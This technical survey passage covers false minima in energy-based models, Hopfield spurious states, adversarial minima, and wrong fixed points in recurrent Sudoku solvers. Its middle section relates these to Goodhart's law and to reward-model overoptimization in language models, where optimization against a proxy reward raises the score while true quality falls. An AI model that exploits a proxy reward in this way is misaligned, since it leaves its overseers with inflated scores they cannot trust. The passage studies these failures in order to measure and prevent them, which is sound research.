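Contrastive divergence uses short sampling runs that start from the data, so it shapes the energy only on and around the data and could leave deep holes in regions that training doesn't reach. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, raised this possibility when introducing the method. He noted that a model might accidentally give high probability to regions far from the data, but thought this unlikely if the energy is smooth and training constrains its height and curvature at the data. If it did happen, long sampling runs could find these regions and training could then remove them.

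Hinton, Welling and colleagues raised the problem again in undated slides titled *Learning Energy-Based Models of High-Dimensional Data*. They noted that short runs from the data would never sample strong modes far away, and asked whether this mattered in practice. It did for restricted Boltzmann machines. In *Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines using Approximations to the Likelihood Gradient*, Tieleman (2008) compared samples from two models of handwritten digits. The model trained with persistent chains produced recognisable digits, while the one trained with single steps from the data produced shapes that were mostly not digits, though some vaguely resembled a 3.

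Even a smooth energy can place much of its probability far from the data, because distant regions of a high-dimensional space can be so large. Take images of 28 by 28 pixels, and suppose some distant region is twice as wide in each of the 784 directions as the region that holds the data. Its volume is 2^784 times as large, or about e^543, so its energy could be 543 units higher than that of the data and it would still hold as much probability. When the energy is used as a density, a region can therefore be dangerous without being a minimum, if its energy isn't high enough to offset its volume. If someone will only minimise the energy, such a region is harmless as long as descent leads out of it.

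*Using Fast Weights to Improve Persistent Contrastive Divergence* (Tieleman and Hinton, 2009) describes how training can fill in a false minimum. If a low-energy region holds a larger share of the chains than of the data, each weight update raises its energy until enough of the chains escape. A false minimum that no chain enters gets no such correction, so unusual starting points can reveal minima that ordinary runs miss.

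False minima can also survive close to the data if chains take a long time to reach them. In another experiment by Gagnon and Lajoie, a chain of 20,000 steps reached an image of the digit 1 and never left, even though they warped the image slightly every 100 steps to dislodge it. They think training chains didn't have time to reach the 1, so training didn't raise its energy enough. When they also warped the images during training, long chains moved between digits much more freely.

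### Spurious states in Hopfield networks

The Hopfield network is the oldest example of the problem, and simple enough to solve exactly. It stores K patterns ξ¹ to ξᴷ, each a list of N values that are +1 or −1. Apart from a constant, its energy is

E(x) = −½ Σ (ξᵘ · x)²,

where the sum runs over the stored patterns and the dot product measures how well x matches each one. To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged copy and flips single units as long as this lowers the energy.

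Some false minima follow from the formula. Reversing every sign in x leaves each squared term unchanged, so the negative of a stored pattern has the same energy as the pattern.

Other false minima are mixtures. Take three random patterns and let each unit of x follow the majority. Each pattern agrees with the majority in three quarters of its units, so its dot product with x is N/2. For large N and few patterns, the energy of the mixture is about

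−½ × 3 × (N/2)² = −(3/8)N²,

compared with −½N² for a stored pattern. The mixture is also stable, because the pull on each unit is proportional to the sum of the three patterns there, which has the majority's sign. Here energy does help, since the mixture is only three quarters as deep as a true memory. Plain descent can still stop there.

Stored patterns interfere with each other more as their number grows. Pham's doctoral thesis, *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), reviews the classical result that a network of N units can hold about 0.14N random patterns. Beyond that, the stored patterns all become unretrievable at once. In 1983, Hopfield and colleagues proposed a remedy they called unlearning, in which the network runs freely and the weights then change to raise the energy of the state it ends up in. Maximum-likelihood training likewise raises the energy of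 the model's own samples.

In this literature, a spurious state is any stable state that nobody stored. On structured data, such a state can be a sensible generalisation rather than an error. For example, Hinton (2002) fitted a model to clusters of points on a grid with one cluster missing, and samples from the fitted model filled in the missing cluster. Kalaj and colleagues (2024), in *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples*, found something similar in Hopfield networks whose patterns are combinations of shared features. Once the network had stored enough examples, it also had stable states at combinations that were not among them. They explain these states as spurious mixtures of the learned features, formed in the same way as the mixtures of three patterns above. *Transient dynamics of associative memory models* (2025) lists several other settings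 in which a state that is spurious under the classical theory is a sensible generalisation.

In *Inferring Concepts from Noisy Examples in Hopfield-like Neural Networks*, Benedetti, Dotsenko and colleagues (2026) changed the learning rule so that it corrects for correlations in the whole population of examples instead of the particular training set. The network could then infer an underlying concept from a limited number of noisy examples. Their theory attributes this to many additional states that exist alongside the standard Hopfield ones and appear and vanish either smoothly or in sudden jumps.

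Pham looked for spurious states in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Models trained on few images reproduced them, while those trained on many produced new ones. Near the boundary between the two, the spurious states appeared as images that matched no training example but that the model generated repeatedly. In a two-dimensional version with training points on a circle, these states emerged at around nine points, and with 1,000 points the low-energy region became a continuous ring. Larger networks needed more training images before they began to generalise, as a memory with more capacity would. Pham regards the repeated new images as an early sign of generalisation but has not shown that they cause it. The comparison with energy functions is approximate, because a diffusion model's updates need not follow the slope of any single function.

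Someone judging a minimum therefore has to check separately whether it is a good answer or a realistic example, because its absence from the training set is not evidence against it.

### Adversarial minima

An adversarial minimum looks almost the same as the point where the run began, unlike all the false minima described so far. It differs from an ordinary image or answer by small, noise-like changes that lower the energy without making the image or answer better.

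These changes can be very small and still lower the energy substantially, as a rough calculation shows. Let g be the gradient of the energy at an image with n pixel values. If each value moves by δ in its own downhill direction, the energy falls by about δ times the sum of the absolute slopes. If the slopes are roughly Gaussian, that sum is about 0.8 × √n × ‖g‖. The 2019 face-paper model trained on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps had an average gradient size of 0.49 and n = 3,072, which gives a sum of about 22. A change of 8 brightness levels out of 255, which is hard to see, is a δ of 0.063 and lowers the energy by about 1.4. Random changes of the same size typically alter it by only 0.03. In the model trained with 5 steps, whose gradient was 16 times as large, the downhill change lowers the energy by about 22, which multiplies the image's probability density under the model by more than a billion.

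These estimates use only the slope at a photograph, which may differ from the average slope during sampling. They still show that keeping the lowest-energy result of several runs is risky, because a difference of one or two units may reflect invisible grain.

The same calculation explains adversarial examples, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). These are images with small changes that make a classifier choose the wrong class. A classifier gives each class a score, and the negative of that score can serve as an energy, E(x, y) = −score of class y. Searching for a change that makes the classifier output "cat" is then descent on the energy for "cat", and a successful attack finds a low-energy image that doesn't contain a cat.

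Ordinary classifier training doesn't determine the slope of this energy. The predicted probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding the same function of x to every score can change the shape of each class's energy without changing any prediction.

Adversarial training alters images to fool the classifier at each update, then trains it to classify them correctly. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared the input gradients of classifiers trained with and without it. The gradients looked like noise in ordinary classifiers but followed edges and other visible features of the object in adversarially trained ones. Large changes to an image along the latter gradients made it look to a person like the class the classifier now predicted. The adversarially trained classifiers were less accurate on unaltered images.

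A year later, in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar and colleagues used an adversarially trained classifier to generate images. They started from a blurry random image typical of a class and raised the class score by gradient steps within a limited distance. This is good evidence that the slopes are meaningful over a much larger region than the one attacked in training. But this procedure also starts from a fixed kind of image and stays within a set distance, so it doesn't show that the minima beyond that distance are good.

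*Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza and colleagues, 2024) measured the energies of attacked images directly, combining the scores of all classes into one energy per image. Attacks that only pushed an image away from its correct class made its energy much lower than the original's, while attacks towards a chosen wrong class raised it. A filter that accepts low-energy images therefore can't screen out adversarial images in general, since it would accept the first kind ahead of real photographs.

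### Wrong but stable answers in recurrent reasoners

Puzzle solvers that repeatedly update an internal state also have false minima, even when they have no learned energy. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which applies the same update repeatedly and decodes an answer from the final state. The model's designers assumed that the state would stop changing once the answer was right. The model solved 55.0% of a set of very hard Sudokus.

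In many of the failed runs, the internal state converged to a fixed point, where further updates no longer change it, but the decoded grid was wrong. Other runs stayed near such a point for many updates and then jumped to the correct solution. Neither behaviour was visible in the error averaged over all puzzles, which fell smoothly with every update. On single puzzles, the error typically dropped fast, stayed level for a long time, and then either fell suddenly to zero or never reached it.

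For one puzzle of the second kind, Ren and Liu started the model from many states on a plane through both the wrong fixed point and the right one. Each state moved towards the nearer fixed point, with a clear boundary between the two regions. The model reached the solution in one or two updates from the correct side of the boundary, but from the other side it was stuck for a long and variable time, sometimes permanently.

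To see why the wrong point might be attractive, they counted rule violations in the decoded grid, adding one for each repeat of a digit in a row, column or box. A legal grid scores zero. On the plane they tested, the wrong fixed point was a shallow local minimum of this count. Moving from it towards the right answer raised the count slightly before lowering it to zero.

Such minima are easy to construct by hand. Swapping two digits in the same row and box of a solved Sudoku leaves the row and box complete but creates a repeat in each of the two columns, so the count is 2. Correcting one of the two cells fixes its column, but the row, the box and the other column then each contain a repeat, which raises the count to 3. No other change to a single cell gives a lower count. Any search that changes one cell at a time and accepts only improvements therefore gets stuck at the grid with two wrong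 cells, even though the grid with one wrong cell is closer to the solution.

Ren and Liu warn against concluding that the network minimises this count. The evidence for the local minimum comes from a two-dimensional slice of a much larger space. The wrong fixed points exist whether or not that interpretation is right, and they also appeared, less often, when the model solved mazes.

The model also had the opposite fault. On Sudokus with only one row or one cell left to fill in, it kept a stable correct answer only about 75% of the time. In some runs it found the solution and then moved away from it, like the descent in the earlier example that passes through 3 on its way to a minimum at 4. Ren and Liu attribute this to the training set, which contained only very hard puzzles, so the network was rarely trained to leave a nearly finished grid unchanged. When they added an easier copy of each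 training puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in, the drift disappeared. Accuracy on the hard puzzles rose only to 59.9%, however, so most of the failures on those puzzles had another cause.

Giving the model several attempts raised accuracy much more. Ren and Liu relabelled the digits of each puzzle to create nine equivalent versions, ran ten checkpoints from the same training run, and took a majority vote among the attempts that halted. This raised accuracy from 55.0% to 85.4% without the easier training puzzles, and to 96.9% with them. For most of the puzzles that the original model failed, then, some combination of labelling and checkpoint led to the right answer. The vote works because wrong fixed points vary between attempts more than the correct solution does, so it would fail on a puzzle where every labelling and checkpoint gave the same wrong answer.

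## How this relates to Goodhart's law and reward-model overoptimization

A false minimum does little harm until someone searches for low energy, and a harder search is more likely to find it. Goodhart's law describes a similar problem. Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers rely on them for control. The popular version of the law is that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target.

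In machine learning, the best-studied case of Goodhart's law is the reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers in place of a human judge. Overoptimization happens when the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Minimising an energy is equivalent to maximising a reward equal to its negative, so measurements on reward models may help predict how a learned energy will behave when minimised. How well they do so depends on what the energy was trained to fit.

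### Four types of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

| Type | Mechanism | Example with a learned energy |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting by an imperfect measure also selects for its errors | Keeping the lowest-energy candidate of many |
| Extremal | Optimization reaches a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds | Running far past the training length |
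| Causal | An intervention changes the measure without improving the goal | Adding a feature that usually accompanies quality |
| Adversarial | An agent with different goals exploits the measure | Altering a picture to pass an energy filter |

The causal type of Goodhart's law arises from intervening rather than selecting. Choosing among photographs leaves them unchanged, but descent changes the pixels. If good photographs tend to have sharp edges, the energy function may assign lower energy to sharp edges in general, and descent can then lower a bad picture's energy by adding them. This is hard to distinguish from a regressional effect using the scores alone.

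The adversarial type of Goodhart's law requires an agent, so the adversarial minima in the previous section don't fit it when plain gradient descent finds them. They are named after deliberate attacks on classifiers, but gradient descent has no goals and reaches them because of an error in the energy. A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that the adversarial type refers to agents while the regressional and extremal types are statistical. It also questions whether the original law was about the regressional type. This matters in practice because a purely regressional error makes optimization less useful but not harmful.

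### Choosing the lowest energy of many

Suppose a candidate's score, −E, is its quality plus an independent error, and both are Gaussian. If quality has variance σ² and the error has variance τ², a candidate whose score is s above average has an expected quality of

s × σ²/(σ² + τ²)

above average. With both variances equal to 1, half of the apparent advantage is real. The best of 16 candidates then scores about 2.50 above average, and its expected quality is 1.25 above average. Trying more candidates always raises the expected quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as apparently the easiest type to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the correction. The correction fixes the estimate of the winner's quality, but the noise still makes the choice worse.

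Rare, large errors behave differently. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 and energy equals minus quality, except that one candidate in 1,000 has an energy 20 units too low. The table gives the average quality of the lowest-energy candidate.

| Number of candidates | No faulty energies | Faulty candidates have ordinary quality | Faulty candidates all have quality −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
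| 16 | 1.77 | 1.74 | 1.71 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.27 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.37 | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.50 | −2.00 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 2.50 | −2.00 |

With 1,000 candidates, one is faulty on average, and a faulty candidate is selected whenever one is present. With 100,000, about 100 are faulty, and if their quality is ordinary, the best of them is good. Quality therefore falls and later recovers as the number of candidates grows. If faulty energies tend to come with poor quality, as they do for oversaturated images, quality does not recover.

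Dai and Du point out that keeping the lowest-energy candidate is the same as best-of-N sampling, a standard method for language models, with the reward r = −E. If p₀ is the distribution of the candidates and no two scores are equal, the winner has the distribution

N × p₀(x) × F(x)^(N−1),

where F(x) is the fraction of candidates with higher energy than x. Since F is at most 1, choosing among N candidates can make any output at most N times as likely. If one candidate in 1,000 is faulty, the best of 16 is faulty at most 1.6% of the time, however low its energy.

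The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the winner's distribution from p₀ is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N,

which is about 1.84 nats for N = 16 (a nat is the unit that natural logarithms give). The divergence grows slowly, to 5.9 nats for 1,000 candidates and 10 nats for 60,000. If the candidates are the end points of descents, p₀ is the distribution of those end points, so the limit covers only the final choice. The descents themselves have no such limit, and a few more steps can move every one of them from a good answer to a false minimum.

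### Running past the data

Long runs are mainly a problem of extremal Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and warns that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply.

Manheim and Garrabrant give two causes for a fitted relationship failing outside the region its data came from. The first is model insufficiency, where the fit is a good approximation within that region and gets worse elsewhere. The second is a change in regime, where the relationship itself is different in the new region, so even a perfect fit to the data would fail there.

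The first cause is easy to see in engineering design problems where a simulator can compute the true objective. In offline design optimization, which Brandon Trabucco and colleagues studied in 2021, an engineer has a fixed set of past designs with measured scores. The engineer trains a network to predict the scores, then changes a design to raise its predicted score. The simulator gives the new design's true score.

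As a small example, suppose a design is a single number x with a true score of 2x − x², which is highest at x = 1. The past designs are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The best-fitting straight line through their scores is 1.5x + 0.04, which is off by at most 0.042 on that range.

| Design x | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (best past design) | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.54 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.29 | 0.75 |
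| 2 | 3.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.54 | −3 |

Following the line at first raises the true score from 0.75 to 1. By x = 1.5 the gain is gone, and beyond that the design is worse than the one the engineer started with. Tests on held-out designs from the original range would not reveal this decline.

### The reward-energy identity

The usual protection for language models is a penalty for moving away from a reference distribution p₀, which is normally the model before optimization. The aim is to find the distribution q that maximizes

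(mean of r over q) − b × KL(q‖p₀),

where b is the weight of the penalty. To solve this, define

π(x) = p₀(x) exp(r(x)/b) / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r = b(log π − log p₀ + log Z). Substituting this for r turns the objective into

b log Z − b × KL(q‖π).

Only the last term depends on q, and it is largest when q = π. The best distribution is therefore an energy-based model with the energy

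E(x) = −log p₀(x) − r(x)/b.

Dai and Du note that b limits how far the result moves from the reference p₀, and so how much it can exploit an inaccurate reward. As b goes to zero, the result concentrates on the highest-reward points that p₀ allows.

Minimising a learned score directly, E = −r, drops the term −log p₀ from the energy. Suppose, in one dimension, that the reward rises at a constant rate, r = sx, as it can when an energy keeps falling with contrast, and that p₀ is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance v. With the −log p₀ term, the energy is x²/(2v) − sx/b, up to a constant, and its minimum is at x = vs/b. Without that term, the energy is −sx, which has no minimum.

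In this example, stopping early has exactly the same effect as the penalty. K noiseless descent steps of size η on −sx, starting from points drawn from p₀, move every point by ηKs, which gives a Gaussian with mean ηKs and variance v. The penalized optimum is the same Gaussian if b = v/(ηK), so running twice as long is equivalent to halving b. The KL divergence from the starting distribution is (ηKs)²/(2v), which grows with the square of the number of steps.

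The match is exact only when the slope is constant, which isn't the case in real networks. The comparison still explains how a short run can behave well on an energy with no sensible minimum, because the starting points and the step count can act as an implicit reference term.

### Measuring overoptimization in reward models

Later work on this problem builds on the measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked the gold score during optimization.

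They optimized in two ways, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights to raise the proxy score. In both, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d = √KL as the distance from the initial model, the gold scores fitted

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

R is the gain over the initial model, and α and β are constants that differ between the methods. The peaks follow by calculus:

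| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is back to zero | 2 times the peak distance | 2.72 times the peak distance |

For best-of-16, d is √1.84, or about 1.35, so 16 candidates fall short of the peak if α is more than about 2.7 times β. If α were 4 times β, the peak would come at 4 nats, or about 147 candidates. These ratios are only illustrations, since α and β have to be fitted for each reward model.

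Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxy reward models were safer to optimize against. In best-of-n, both constants, α and β, changed smoothly with the proxy's size. In reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted all sizes, and only β fell as the proxy grew. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to extremal effects and interpret its decline as a sign that larger proxies are more robust. They relate α to regressional effects, which make the gold score rise less than the proxy score.

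More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons improved the gold score, but repeating the same 2,000 four times did not. The size of the language model mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model started from a higher score and gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter model, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

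KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimization methods. Reinforcement learning reached a much larger divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, as in the constant-slope example. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead of the divergence. Adding an explicit KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Its effect on the gold score resembled that of stopping early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

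The curves are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can depart from them. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, so the gold model is evidently an imperfect judge too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the gap between labels and what people really want.

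They also used the fitted curve to estimate the benefit of refitting the reward model on fresh feedback. If optimization covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. This assumes that the constants stay the same and that distances add across rounds. Maximum-likelihood training of an energy function does something similar at every update by raising the energy at the model's current samples.

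### Heavy-tailed errors

Gao's curves show that the gold score falls, but not why. If the errors were independent and Gaussian, the score would keep rising. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. The paper distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

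Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, apply the idea to KL penalties. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. They prove that if the rewards under p₀ are heavy-tailed, other distributions can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from p₀.

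The construction moves a little probability to very rare, very high rewards. If the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, shifting probability to make it 10/t raises the average reward by about 15, whatever t is. The KL divergence from the original distribution is roughly (10/t) × log(10t²), which is 0.16 nats for t = 1,000 and 0.0025 for t = 100,000. With an exponential tail, where the original chance is exp(−t), the same shift gives a divergence of about 10 nats however large t is.

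The reward-energy identity also fails for a heavy-tailed reward, because the average of exp(r/b) over p₀ is infinite for every b. Z is then infinite, and the penalized problem has no best distribution. If the error is the only heavy-tailed part of the reward, nearly all of the extra reward can come from error, and the outputs may be no better than before.

Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite when quality and error are independent and light-tailed and quality has no upper limit. Under some further conditions, weakening the penalty enough makes the average quality arbitrarily high. This result covers only the limit. In the table of faulty candidates, those with ordinary quality have errors that are bounded and independent of quality, yet the average quality falls from 2.27 to 1.37 as the penalty weakens toward that limit.

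It also matters whether the error is independent of quality. Suppose quality is a standard Gaussian, and the error is zero unless quality is between −1 and 1, where the error is Gaussian with a variance of 4. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores come almost entirely from candidates in this middle range with large errors. As the required score rises, the average quality of the candidates that meet it therefore approaches 1, the top of that range, instead of growing without limit.

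Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice using two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a language model, and they searched directly for sequences with extreme rewards. The evidence was mostly consistent with light tails, although one plot for random sequences was ambiguous. The best sequence from the search was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They think Gao and colleagues saw a peak because error and quality were dependent, but say the reward models in that study may also have had heavy tails.

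A light tail is less reassuring for a learned energy. It shows that random draws from p₀ rarely have extreme energies, but descent follows the slope and can reach a minimum that would never turn up in 16,000 samples.

### How much data supports how much search

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far one can optimize for a given amount of preference data. In their theoretical model, answers have independent Gaussian rewards with standard deviation σ, and the data consist of M comparisons between pairs of answers. If the optimized policy may move K nats from a reference that knows nothing about the rewards, its gain is at most

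σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

An answer that appears in no comparison has an expected reward no better than average, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among the 2M or fewer in the data. The best of n Gaussian draws grows like √(2 log n), so the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

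In the experiment, a gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on increasing amounts of this data. For each proxy, they found the number of candidate answers that gave the highest gold score, trying up to 8,192 for each of 128 new prompts.

For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores, compared with 99.0% for a line in log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. With noisy labels, log M fit slightly better than √(log M), so the data for this proxy don't show which logarithmic form is right. For the larger proxies, √(log M) had a clearer advantage when labels were noiseless.

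Either way, more data helps only a little. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the peak by about 40%.

The theory describes where gains stop, and the experiment fits only the peaks, so neither gives a law for the damage after that point. In the proof that the limit is nearly reachable, the proxy is the best possible estimate given the data, so further search brings no gain but does no harm, which is the weak form of Goodhart's law. A neural network fitted to the same data has no such guarantee away from that data.

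### Where the comparison breaks down

A reward model is a proxy for answer quality, fitted to judgements of a known set of answers. Optimization usually begins among similar answers, where a higher score tends to mean a better answer. Goodhart's law describes how that relationship weakens under optimization pressure.

If an energy function was trained with short sampling runs, those runs may never have reached its minima, so low energy may never have indicated quality there. The fall in energy along a run isn't a consistent measure of quality either, because it depends mainly on the number of steps used in training.

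The peaks also have different causes. In Gao's experiments, the peak depended on the size of the proxy and the amount of its training data. With a non-convergent energy, quality peaks when sampling runs for about as many steps as it did in training, as Agoritsas and colleagues showed. Retraining on the same data with a different number of sampling steps can tell these cases apart. If the peak moves with the number of steps, the training regime caused it, and more data alone would not remove it.

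A KL penalty keeps a language model close to p₀, which already produces sensible answers. With many image energies, the search starts from noise, so a penalty for moving away from the start would be useless. A reference term that helps would have to come from a separate model of realistic images.

Unrolled training is a mixed case because the quality of its answers can be measured directly, but the loss constrains the end point and not the energy values. *Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (2026), which describes a planner that descends an energy over a sequence of internal states, lists a related limitation. Its energy scores the structure of the sequence and not the quality of the decoded output, so low energy doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The planner also takes a fixed number of steps and cannot detect when further steps do harm.

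The comparison with reward models works best when the energy function was trained on candidates labelled good or bad, as a learned verifier is. Researchers can then measure its errors on held-out candidates before optimizing against it.

### Does joining the generator and the verifier help?

Gladstone and colleagues argue that the adversarial problem comes from separating the network that proposes answers from the one that checks them. In an Energy-Based Transformer, one network does both, generating answers by descending the energy it uses to check them. They claim this resolves the adversarial problem.

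A plausible mechanism is that training corrects false minima as the network's own search finds them. Every training run descends on the current energy, so if it ends at a false minimum with a wrong answer, the loss changes the slopes that led there. This is a little like adversarial training. A separate reward model gets no such correction unless someone collects new labels for the answers that exploit it.

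Gladstone and colleagues' evidence comes from choosing the lowest-energy prediction among several. In models trained on little text, choosing from 10 predictions was hardly better than choosing from 2, and occasionally worse. They suggest that the larger sample sometimes included a bad prediction with very low energy. With more training data, the advantage of 10 over 2 grew. In a related test, the benefit of choosing from 5 predictions, compared with making no choice, rose from 4–8% to 10–14% over training.

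These results support the narrower claim that more training data makes the energy a better guide among a few candidates. They don't isolate the effect of coupling, because the experiment has no separate verifier trained on the same data for comparison. Gao and colleagues found that more data reduced overoptimization in separate reward models too, so the trend could appear without coupling.

The search was also mild. Choosing from 10 candidates corresponds to at most 1.40 nats, whereas the best-of-n experiments on reward models went to 8 or 10 nats. Quality could rise up to 1.40 nats and still peak soon after. The models had at most 800 million parameters, and the much larger gains that Gladstone and colleagues predict at the scale of modern language models are extrapolations.

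Evidence from language models suggests that removing the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without fitting a reward model first. It uses GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the gold score. These methods still overoptimize, and Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fits their results well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. The models they train are not energy-based transformers and don't search at inference time, so this evidence is indirect.

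When the same energy function both finds and verifies answers, the verification isn't an independent check. If the energy is too low at a wrong answer, that error draws the descent toward the answer and then makes the verifier accept it. A separately trained verifier may make different mistakes and reject it. Training can correct only the false minima that its own runs reach, and runs of two or three steps miss many that a longer search can find.

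## How to train an energy that survives longer runs

Training corrects more false minima if its runs go further, start from more places or vary more between updates. Some methods instead specify the slope of the energy around each real example or correct answer, so training doesn't depend on a run getting there. Most of these methods take more compute than training with short runs, and few studies have tested them on runs much longer than those used in training.

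### Running the sampler to convergence

The most direct remedy for short-run training is to sample for long enough. For 32 by 32 pixel colour images, Nijkamp and colleagues' recipe in the *Anatomy* paper combines the 10,000 stored images and 500-step runs described earlier with noise of 0.015 per step and plain stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.0005. Each update takes five times as many sampling steps as in the short-run models, but only a fortieth as many as it would need if each run started from fresh noise.

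Even with the right noise, training produces a non-convergent energy if it uses too few steps or too high a learning rate. Nijkamp and colleagues also found that Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, improved the short-run models but seemed to prevent a realistic steady state. Tulinski and colleagues worked out that persistent chains have to keep up with the changing weights, which probably explains this result. Adam can keep making large updates when the gradients are small, which leaves the stored images less time to adjust. The recipe needs none of the Gaussian priors, normalization layers or weight penalties that earlier work used to stabilize training.

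Even with 500 well-tuned steps per update, sampling explores some properties of an image very slowly. Over those 500 steps, the noise moves a single pixel value by about 0.015 × √500 ≈ 0.34, a good part of its range. The same noise moves the average of all 3,072 values by only 0.006, because the random changes mostly cancel. After 50,000 steps, the average has moved by about 0.06. Large changes in overall brightness must therefore come from the gradient. Nijkamp and colleagues count long runs as approximate steady-state samples even when the runs cannot cross from one kind of image to another. Their evidence shows that realistic images stay realistic, but not that each kind of image has the right probability.

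### Splitting the task into small amounts of noise

Diffusion recovery likelihood makes convergence easier by giving the sampler a simpler distribution. Gao, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Energy-Based Models by Diffusion Recovery Likelihood*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a training image to get a noisy copy x̃. The sampler then has to recover a clean image from the copy, using the energy

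E(x) + ‖x̃ − x‖²/(2σ²).

The added term is a bowl centred on the noisy copy. It keeps the run near that copy and smooths out hills in E. If E has a curvature of −50 somewhere and σ is 0.1, the bowl adds 100, so the sum curves upwards there and the sampler has one basin to explore instead of two.

The bowl contains no weights, so the update has the same form as in maximum likelihood, with the recovered images as the samples. With exact sampling, enough data and a flexible enough network, this update leads to the correct E. It extracts less information from each image than maximum likelihood does, so the estimate is less precise for the same amount of data.

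A small σ makes sampling easy, but a generator has no slightly noisy image to start from. Ruiqi Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sequence of energies on increasingly noisy images, using one network that receives the noise level as an input. Generation starts from pure noise and moves through the levels from most to least noisy. On CIFAR-10, six levels with 30 steps each scored 9.58 on the measure of the gap between generated and real images. A single level with the same total of 180 steps scored 32.12. Training became unstable with 10 steps per level, and 50 steps per level improved the score only slightly, to 9.36.

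The long-run test used a version with 1,000 noise levels and a sampler with an accept-or-reject test. With 100 steps at each level, or 100,000 in total, the images remained realistic and scored 24.89, compared with 25.12 for the ordinary run of 1,000 steps. This is much better than the oversaturated images of earlier energies, but a quadratic term held each sample near its noisy copy throughout the run. If σ is 0.01, moving one pixel value 0.1 away from the noisy copy raises this term by 50 units of energy, so the sampler would hardly ever reach a false minimum of E that lay further away. The test therefore supports the whole procedure more than it supports the final energy on its own. Estimates of the partition function from runs of different lengths agreed closely, which is some evidence for the energies themselves.

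The long-run test also used a different model from the one that produced the best images. Neither result can be relied on if someone runs plain Langevin dynamics on the last energy in the sequence, because that changes the update rule by dropping the quadratic term that keeps each sample near its noisier version. *Learning Energy-Based Models by Cooperative Diffusion Recovery Likelihood* (2023) keeps the sequence of levels and adds a second network that proposes starting points for the sampler. It also keeps the noise gap between neighbouring levels small, because the recovery step is easy to sample only when that gap is small.

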